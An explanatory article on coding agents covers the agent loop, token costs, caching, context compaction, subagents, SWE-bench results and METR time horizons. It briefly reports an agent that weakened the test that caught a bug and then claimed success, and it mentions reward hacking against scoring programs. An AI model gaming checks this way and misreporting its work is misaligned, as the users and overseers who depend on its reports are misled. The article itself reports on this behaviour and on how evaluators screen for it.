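# Coding agents and what they can accomplish with large compute budgets

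## What is a coding agent?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little or no human help. A person describes a job in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix or a program to build. The agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs it, checks the result and continues until it finishes the job or reaches a limit. A small repair can take a few minutes, while the largest jobs take days.

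Every coding agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and code to predict what text comes next. The model works in tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Bolin (2026), an engineer on OpenAI's agent Codex, explains how the model generates text in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Software first converts the input text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text. Using a trained model this way is called inference, and AI companies charge for it by the token.

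A model on its own can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, opens files and runs programs for it. At the start of a run (one attempt at one task), the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web search. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and supplies the details. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model responds with a call to the "shell" tool containing the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

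The model keeps no memory between these calls in Codex, so the harness resends the whole history every time. If each turn adds *k* tokens, a run of *n* turns sends *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* tokens, or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. A hundred turns of 1,000 tokens each leave a history of only 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about five million. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation. The provider stores the results for the part of the text that has not changed, and by Bolin's account the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the history instead of its square. The cost calculations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on two of the company's Claude models, put cached input at a tenth of the normal price. Caching only works if the beginning of the text stays exactly the same, and Codex once lost the benefit because a bug listed the tools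 in a different order from one call to the next.

The context window also sets a hard limit on length. It is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. The version of GPT-4 that researchers tested on coding tasks in 2023 had a window of 32,768 tokens, while Anthropic's mid-2026 evaluations used windows of up to a million. A run that exceeds the window can continue only if the harness shortens the history, usually by compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary.

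### One bug fix, turn by turn

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* describes a small repair from start to finish. The user's only request is to fix the failing tests in the file `auth.ts`. Tests are short programs that run a piece of code and check that it behaves correctly.

1. The model calls the command-line tool with `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness executes the command and returns the output: three failures.
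2. The model calls the file-reading tool on `auth.ts` and on the file that holds its tests. The harness returns the contents of both, so the error messages, the code and the tests now all sit in the context window.
3. The model calls the editing tool to change `auth.ts`, then runs `npm test` again. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes a sentence reporting the fix and makes no tool call. The harness takes this as the end of the run and hands the message to the user, along with the token count and the cost.

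The agent wasn't told where the bug was, so it used the first test run to find it and the second to check the fix. Longer runs work the same way but involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls instead of a handful. The user can set a budget in turns or dollars, and a two-turn budget would have ended this run just before the edit. Anthropic's harness has no such limit by default.

A repair can pass its tests and still be wrong. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that makes one of the tools it covers, begins with a case in which an agent fixes a function and reports success, but has weakened the check that caught the bug.

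The same repair looks different with older kinds of AI assistance. Code completion suggests the next few lines where the programmer is typing, so the programmer must already have found the right place in the right file. A chat assistant can diagnose the fault if the user pastes in the code and the error message, but, as Anthropic notes, it responds only with text that the user must apply. The user then does the harness's job by hand, making the edit, running the tests and pasting the next error back into the chat. A coding agent automates these steps, so it can work through a hundred failed attempts while its user is asleep.

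### From question answering to software

The loop predates the products and was described in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* had a language model alternate between actions, which affect the outside world and return an observation, and "thoughts", which change nothing outside the model but join the context and so influence later steps. An agent picks its next action from a set *A*, based on everything it has seen and done so far. To include thoughts, ReAct enlarged that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language.

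The tasks were modest. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia for a title, look up a phrase on the page, or give an answer. Yao and colleagues stopped runs after five or seven steps because more steps did not help, and the model often failed by repeating the same thought and action. On one set of questions, the method scored slightly worse than reasoning without tools, 27.4% against 29.4%. It did much better against specially trained systems, beating them by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 in a simulated online shop.

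Software soon became the main testing ground, largely because a computer can check the answer. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Each task supplied the issue and the project's code, 438,000 lines on average, and required a change that passed tests the model could not see. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. None of these systems was an agent, because a search program chose which files the model saw, and the model wrote its change in one go without running anything. Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when given exactly the files that the human programmers had edited.

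*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping team at Princeton, then put a model in a loop. With a budget of $4 per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the same 2,294 tasks, against 3.8% for the best earlier system. Much of the team's work went into the harness. Its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejected changes that broke the code's syntax. On a subset of 300 tasks, the model solved 18.0% with this harness and 11.0% with a plain Linux command line. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines cut the harness's score from 18.0% to 12.7%.

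That advantage seems to have shrunk as models improved. *SWE-MILE* (2026) briefly surveys the many designs developers tried after SWE-agent, from Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating, to mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the model scored 83%. It scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex harness. This is one model on one benchmark, and the tasks suit a bare command line unusually well, but the gap seen in 2024 does not appear in these results.

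Companies developed commercial tools alongside this research. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that works on its own remote machine. Cursor, a code editor, first offered completion and chat and later added an agent. In early 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, which runs in the programmer's terminal, and OpenAI released the terminal version of Codex in April. The name Codex now also covers a cloud service and an editor extension, and all three versions use the same harness. By September 2026, OpenChamber's comparison covered 36 tools, some of which run their own agent while others provide an interface to another developer's agent.

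Usage grew fast in 2026. Codex had passed 20 million weekly users by August, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), a Chinese business report, though that count may include users of OpenAI's agent for office work. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, according to the same report. The leading models used in these tools at the end of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises that the model can work on ambiguous problems "for days" and direct subagents, which are other agents that it starts and supervises.

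### What SWE-bench did and did not measure

For more than two years, SWE-bench was the field's standard benchmark, mostly in a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset of 500 tasks, which software engineers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Scores rose until there was little room for improvement. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the best results for the six months up to February 2026, and Anthropic reported the June score for Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access version of Claude Fable 5.

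| Date | System | Tasks | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, single response | full set, 2,294 | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | full set, 2,294 | 12.47% | Yang and colleagues |
| About August 2025 | best reported | Verified, 500 | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | best reported | Verified, 500 | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified, 500 | 95.5% | Anthropic |

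The first two rows and the last three use different task sets, so the table shows a general trend, not a single curve. There is also some reason to doubt the top scores. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails. Mythos 5's score of 95.5% leaves only about 22 failures, so it must have passed at least around 60 of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

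Some of those passes may come from good guesses about a project's conventions, and others from memory. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce parts of them. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the task's identification number. Anthropic says it screens its results for memorised solutions, but screening cannot make the solutions private again. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that leaderboards deserve trust only if they publish audits of this kind.

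Memory and lucky guesses cannot plausibly explain most of the rise from 2% to 95%. But SWE-bench tested a narrow skill, finding and fixing already-described faults in well-known Python code. The human fixes in the full set changed 32.8 lines on average, in one or two files. SWE-bench did not test whether an agent could design a program, work out what a vague request meant, or write code that a maintainer would want to keep.

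### Where compute enters

Developers can use computation, or compute, to train a coding agent's model, to let the agent run for longer, or to do more runs at once. The last two are forms of inference compute, the computation that goes into using the model after training.

Early SWE-bench results show the first two separately. With the same single-response method, Claude 2 solved 1.97% of the tasks and its successor Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79%. That gain came from training, although a new model differs in its data and methods as well as in compute. GPT-4 Turbo's results show the effect of a longer run. A single response cost $0.13 on average and solved 1.31% of the tasks, while an agent run cost $1.59 and solved 12.47%. The agent runs therefore cost about 12 times as much and solved about 9.5 times as many tasks. Part of this improvement came from the tools, since extra tokens help a model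 little if it cannot run a test. A run can also use more compute without taking more turns, because many current models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write before each action.

Parallel runs can all attempt the same task, and then one result has to be chosen. For questions with short answers, it is enough to take the most common answer. When Yao and colleagues did this with 21 lines of reasoning sampled without tools, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 33.4%. Two correct programs rarely match line for line, so for code a verifier, such as a test suite or another model, usually selects the result. Several agents can also divide one job among themselves. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 working as a single agent and 93.3% for a team.

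## How does an agent keep working for hours or days?

An agent that works for days may take thousands of steps. Resending the whole history at every step soon becomes expensive, and eventually the history no longer fits in the context window. Developers deal with this by shortening the history, moving parts of it into files, restarting the model with a fresh context, or giving some of the work to another agent with its own context window.

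### What a long run costs

Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of context (instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request) and each step adds 1,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 11,000 at the second and 109,000 at the hundredth. The total is

100 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 5,950,000 tokens.

The final context is only 110,000 tokens long, so the model has read each token in it about 54 times on average. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements of eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified in which input also made up most of the tokens. The agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat or a single reasoning question.

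Caching makes this affordable. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens without caching. With caching, new tokens cost $10 per million to process and store, and stored tokens cost $0.20 per million to reuse. In the example, 109,000 tokens are new and the other 5.84 million are repeats. The table compares the input costs of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, using OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for the latter's prices.

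| Input cost of the 100-step run | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $47.60 | $59.50 |
| With caching: new tokens | $1.09 | $1.36 |
| With caching: repeated tokens | $1.17 | $5.84 |
| With caching: total | $2.26 | $7.20 |

Losing the cache is expensive. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for Claude Code users, warns that switching models during a run forces the new model to process the whole history again. The cache also expires after five minutes without a request, or after an hour if the user pays more to store it. If it expires during a slow test run just before the hundredth step, that step costs about $1.09 instead of $0.03.

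Caching lowers the price of repeated tokens, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that the model still has to process them. With 1,000 steps instead of 100, the model would read 509.5 million tokens. The input would cost about $112 on Fable 5.2, nearly 50 times as much as for 100 steps, and the history would outgrow the million-token window shortly before the end.

### Does a long context make the model worse?

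Models can also use information less effectively as the context grows. The term "context rot" comes from an evaluation of 18 models, described in *Tokalator* (2026), in which performance fell unevenly as the input grew longer, even on simple tasks. *CORVUS* (2026) cites evidence that longer input can lower performance even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly.

For coding agents, a more direct test is to compare the same agent's results with more and less context. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho et al., 2026) did this with the model Kimi K2.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 59.2% of tasks with its full context and 61.4% when the harness cut the history back at 16,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, the same limit lowered the score from 73.9% to 71.9%. The gain on Terminal-Bench is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, while the loss on SWE-bench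 is somewhat larger. A limit of 8,000 tokens clearly hurt performance, lowering the score by 9 points on Terminal-Bench and 6 on SWE-bench. However, the typical run on both benchmarks is well under 100,000 tokens, so the experiment shows little about how agents perform when the context window is nearly full.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. Nine models worked through synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances over a series of operations. Each doubling of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model saw the full history, and by half when the harness passed on only a running state and the latest turns. The models were old and mostly weak, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the numbers are a poor guide to current agents. But the finding that crude truncation hurts is consistent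 with what happened to Kimi at 8,000 tokens.

### Compaction

The most common way to shorten a history is to have a model summarise it. In Claude Code, the harness resends the conversation followed by an instruction to summarise it, so the model can read nearly all of it from the cache. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* notes that the harness must reserve room in the window for that instruction and the summary. The next request contains the system prompt, the project's standing instructions and the summary, which replaces the conversation.

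If the harness compacts the 1,000-step run's context to 20,000 tokens each time it reaches 110,000, the model reads about 65 million tokens instead of 509.5 million. The cost falls from $112 to about $29, including ten summaries of 10,000 tokens each. Compaction also removes the limit on a run's length, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) could give single runs budgets of up to 30 million tokens.

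The benefit of compaction is easiest to see on work with no natural end. Nguyen and colleagues had agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, in the KernelBench benchmark. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token window before reaching the 200-step limit, typically after about 99 steps, and the average speedup was 1.30×. With compaction, the agent reached 2.23× after 200 steps and 3.58× after 400.

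But a summary can leave out something the agent needs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested this on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue. On average, it finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summariser, it finished 68.5%.

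These losses are probably larger than those in ordinary use. The coding histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, which no current harness would need to compact. The agent also got no more steps than the successful run had left, so some failures may come from the tight step limit. Even so, failed runs were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary left out something critical. When the agent gave up early, the summary had more often presented an untested guess as established. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) explains that this can happen because a summary restates the agent's situation in a different voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

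CliffCompaction, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, deletes tool results longer than 500 characters and shortens tool calls instead of rewriting anything. It keeps the task description and the latest turns in full. If the agent needs a file whose contents were deleted, it can open the file again. Each compaction discards the previous one, so the agent never works from a summary of a summary. The table compares this method with two common ones, using Kimi K2.7 with a limit of 16,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 128,000 on KernelBench.

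| What the harness keeps | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per task | KernelBench speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest turns | 72.8% | $0.26 | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| A written summary | 70.3% | $0.18 | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Verbatim excerpts | 71.3% | $0.19 | 3.58× | $8.32 |

The success rates on SWE-bench are too close to show which method is best. Keeping only the latest turns is clearly the most expensive method, and on SWE-bench it costs even more than keeping everything ($0.24). This is because dropping the oldest turns changes the beginning of the text, so the cache is lost.

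The same problem limits other attempts to save tokens. *Improving the Efficiency of LLM Agent Systems through Trajectory Reduction* (2025) removed 40% to 60% of input tokens without hurting performance, but cut costs by only 21% to 36%. GitHub compresses tool output and saves the originals in case the agent needs them. According to GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, agents almost never opened the originals, task success did not fall significantly, and costs fell only slightly.

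Developers are also training models to compact better. *AutoCompact* (2026) lets the agent decide when to compact, for example after finding a bug and before starting the repair. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that a model trained with compaction solved 38.1% of the tasks on which it had to compact, compared with 28.6% for one trained without it, a gap that could be as small as two tasks out of 21.

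### Notes, plans and version history

Coding agents have an advantage over agents that search the web, because much of their progress is saved in the code. Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps by taking away the agent's history and giving it no summary. When they did this three quarters of the way through a run, the agent had only the original instructions and the partly changed code, and it finished 71.9% of the tasks. An agent that started from the untouched code with the same number of steps left finished 15.6%. With both the changed code and a summary, the agent finished 86.1%. When they removed the history one quarter of the way through, adding a summary did not help.

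On web search tasks, by contrast, the agent did worse the later its conversation was compacted. Its score fell from 52.9% to 34.6% because the evidence it had gathered existed only in the conversation.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends keeping a plan, a specification and a record of decisions and objections on disk. The code alone does not show which approaches the agent rejected, why it made a decision or what it planned to do next. The agent writes these files with its ordinary editing tool and reads them when needed. Compaction does not change the files, and they take up little of the context window until the agent opens them.

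Version control adds a record of progress. With a system such as Git, the agent can save a snapshot of the project, called a commit, with a message describing the change. Later it can list the commits, compare versions or go back to one that worked. Google Cloud advises developers to commit often. It also advises them to use a long session to write a detailed plan, then start a new session to carry it out.

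All of these records depend on what the agent chose to write, and notes become misleading when the code changes and nobody updates them. *Wait...what was I doing?* also observes that an agent that doesn't know what compaction removed has little reason to search for it. The Pi harness therefore opens every compacted context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

### Restarting in a loop

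Once the important information is in files, the harness can throw the conversation away. The best-known version is the Ralph loop, a short script that repeatedly gives the agent the same prompt with an empty history. On each run, the agent reads the plan and the current code, does some work, saves it and stops. *Loop Engineering* (2026) cites the software engineer Osmani's summary of the idea, which is that the repository preserves the work even though the agent doesn't remember it.

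Starting again with a fresh context can help even outside coding. *Quine* (2026) describes an agent that replaces itself with a new instance when its context is nearly full, passing on a short note about its progress. It answered all three of the longest retrieval questions, which had inputs of 178,000 to 279,000 tokens. The same model failed all three when it had to read everything in one context. Three questions are very few, but the result fits the earlier evidence on long inputs.

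Agents also tend to stop too early, and restarting them helps them complete more tasks. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) tested this on 112 long programming tasks in which later parts depend on earlier ones. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 16.96% of the tasks on its own and 25.00% when an outer loop kept it going. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 14.29% to 21.43%. With every type of loop, agents sometimes broke parts that had already worked.

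The loop also needs a reliable way to decide when to stop. If the only test is the agent's claim that it has finished, a restart may repeat a mistake. *Loop Engineering* calls for a stopping condition that a machine can check, independent verification and a limit on cost. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* adds that a loop should distinguish success from being blocked, stalled or out of budget, so that nobody mistakes an exhausted budget for a finished job.

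### Subagents

An agent can also keep material out of its context by having a subagent read it. The main agent writes a brief, and the subagent works in its own context window and returns only its final answer. A subagent might read 50 files totaling 100,000 tokens and return 1,000 tokens. If the main agent had read the files itself and then worked for another 100 steps, it would have reread them at every step, adding 10 million tokens, or about $2 at Fable 5.2's cached price. The subagent also rereads its own context, but only until it finishes.

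A subagent's answer has the same weakness as a compaction summary. The main agent sees only the conclusion, so it may have no reason to doubt it even if the subagent missed something or got it wrong. The main agent's instructions can also leave out a constraint that came up earlier in the conversation. Subagents are therefore better suited to tasks that take a lot of work but have a short answer, such as finding where a program handles passwords, than to tasks whose details matter later. Developers also use subagents to divide a whole project among many agents, which creates coordination problems.

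### Reusing what earlier runs found

A new run on a familiar project usually starts by working out again how to install it, run its tests and navigate its files. Li, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley measured this waste on 60 SWE-bench tasks from six projects (*TokenEconomizer*, 2026). In the second and third tasks in a project, 14% of tool calls repeated something from an earlier task, and this rose to 30% after five tasks. The harness described 23 tools to the model at every step, although the agent never used 16 of them. The ten failed runs, 17% of the total, accounted for 32% of the cost.

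TokenEconomizer is a program that runs alongside an unmodified agent and targets all three problems:

- It drafts one-line notes about the project, such as the right command for running its tests, and gives the agent only those that several earlier tasks have confirmed.
- It removes the descriptions of tools that the agent does not use, and restores them from time to time in case they have become useful.
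- If a run keeps producing the same error or goes on unusually long, it asks another model whether the agent is stuck. It first suggests a different approach and ends the run only if that fails. The extra check matters because 36 of the 50 successful runs also repeated an error at some point.

The team tested TokenEconomizer on 277 SWE-bench tasks with five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Average costs fell by 18.4% to 30.9%, after counting TokenEconomizer's own cost. The share of tasks solved rose slightly in four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the fifth. Lowering the model's effort setting could save more, up to 45.5%, but it reduced the share of tasks solved by 1.8 to 10.3 percentage points.

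Of the three measures, removing unused tools saved the most, 13.2% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.7% with Opus 4.8, because tool descriptions take up space at every step. The notes saved 11.8% and 14.3%, and the check for stuck runs saved 7.1% and 5.4%. Most of the six projects cost more at first, while TokenEconomizer had little information to use, but all six were cheaper by the sixth task.

Ordinary users may not save as much. TokenEconomizer used the benchmark's grader to learn how long a successful run takes, and a developer would need some other signal of success. The tasks were separate bug fixes, though, and Li and colleagues expect a continuous working session to offer more to reuse, which they have not yet tested.

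## How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what agents can do by how long the same work takes a skilled person. An agent's running time is a poor measure because an agent can run for three days and accomplish nothing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

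METR's chart of these horizons against the models' release dates is probably the most widely shared picture of AI progress. It measures something much narrower than whether AI can replace knowledge workers, although people often post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of them, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Some of the measurements are also far more certain than others.

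### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, originally 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each came with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest tasks, such as choosing the shell script from a list of four file names, take a few seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

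METR then times people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts are excluded, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human timings for them.

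Next, the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times in METR's later evaluations. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves. METR also checks for runs that ran out of tokens and for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the intended task.

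The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR models an agent's probability of success *p* on a task of human length *t* as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *t* = *h* gives *p* = 1/2. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual results most likely.

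Suppose an agent makes nine runs at each of four task lengths:

| Human time | Successful runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 9 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 of 9 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 3 of 9 | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 of 9 | 1 to 8 |

Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds of success fall by a factor of four, so β is 1. The odds are even at two hours, halfway between one and four hours on a logarithmic scale. The agent's 50% time horizon is two hours, even though none of the tasks was two hours long. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success at 30 minutes.

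Real results never fit this curve neatly, and there is no deep reason why they should follow it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and treats the curve as a convenience, not a theory of how models fail. A different curve ranked the models in almost the same order.

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

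### What the number does not mean

A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

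The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a user who sees an agent fail can't count on a second attempt to work half the time.

Most importantly, the human times come from people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real issues from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, 27 hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours. METR therefore compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer,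 and says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job.

The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. But agents improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

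*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap with real work is enormous. Naam compared horizons at 80% success in data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI with METR-style estimates for the same models, which were 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates are Naam's conversions from the models' scores on another index, not METR's measurements. The same method gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is about the same as METR's highest *50%* horizon in November, 27 hours, even though 80% horizons have usually been several times shorter than 50% horizons. The conversion therefore probably exaggerates the gap, though correcting it would still leave a large one.

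### From two seconds to 27 hours

METR first published its results in March 2025, estimating that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The current version of the paper includes models up to o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3's was about 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than the horizon of any single model. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend line changes little.

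If the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR found that exponential growth fit the data behind this trend much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite with one of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how the estimates changed, and its last row gives METR's later result for Claude Opus 4.6.

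| Model | Released | Original suite | Version 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 0.5–1.8 h |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h | 5.3 h | 2.8–12.2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12.0 h | 5.3–66 h |

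The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling time of 131 days, extrapolated over a year, multiplies the horizon by about 7, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which means part of the apparent acceleration reflects the choice of tasks.

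The suite then started to become too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When an agent passes this many of the longest tasks, the results no longer show clearly where its success rate falls to half, so the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

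METR's next update, in November 2026, used tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. The update also added open-ended work, and models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

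A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* found the same pace in the January data and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November trend shows no slowdown. If that trend continues, agents would reach a horizon of one working month in about September 2027, well before the range given in the original paper.

However, February's 12 hours and November's 27 hours don't fit on the same trend line. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours would have grown to about 68 in nine months. The simplest explanation is that the tasks changed, and that the 12-hour estimate came from the longest tasks in the old suite, where data were scarcest. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, then raised this to over 100 hours after seeing the result for Opus 4.6. The first forecast now looks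 closer to the November figure, but both forecasts were about the kind of tasks in the old suite.

Some independent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers adjust it towards whatever scored well, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

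### How good are the human times?

The horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, and these are least reliable for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, which METR approximates by averaging several people's times. For estimates made without timing anyone, the same share falls within a factor of four. A task listed at 12 hours could easily be a four-hour task.

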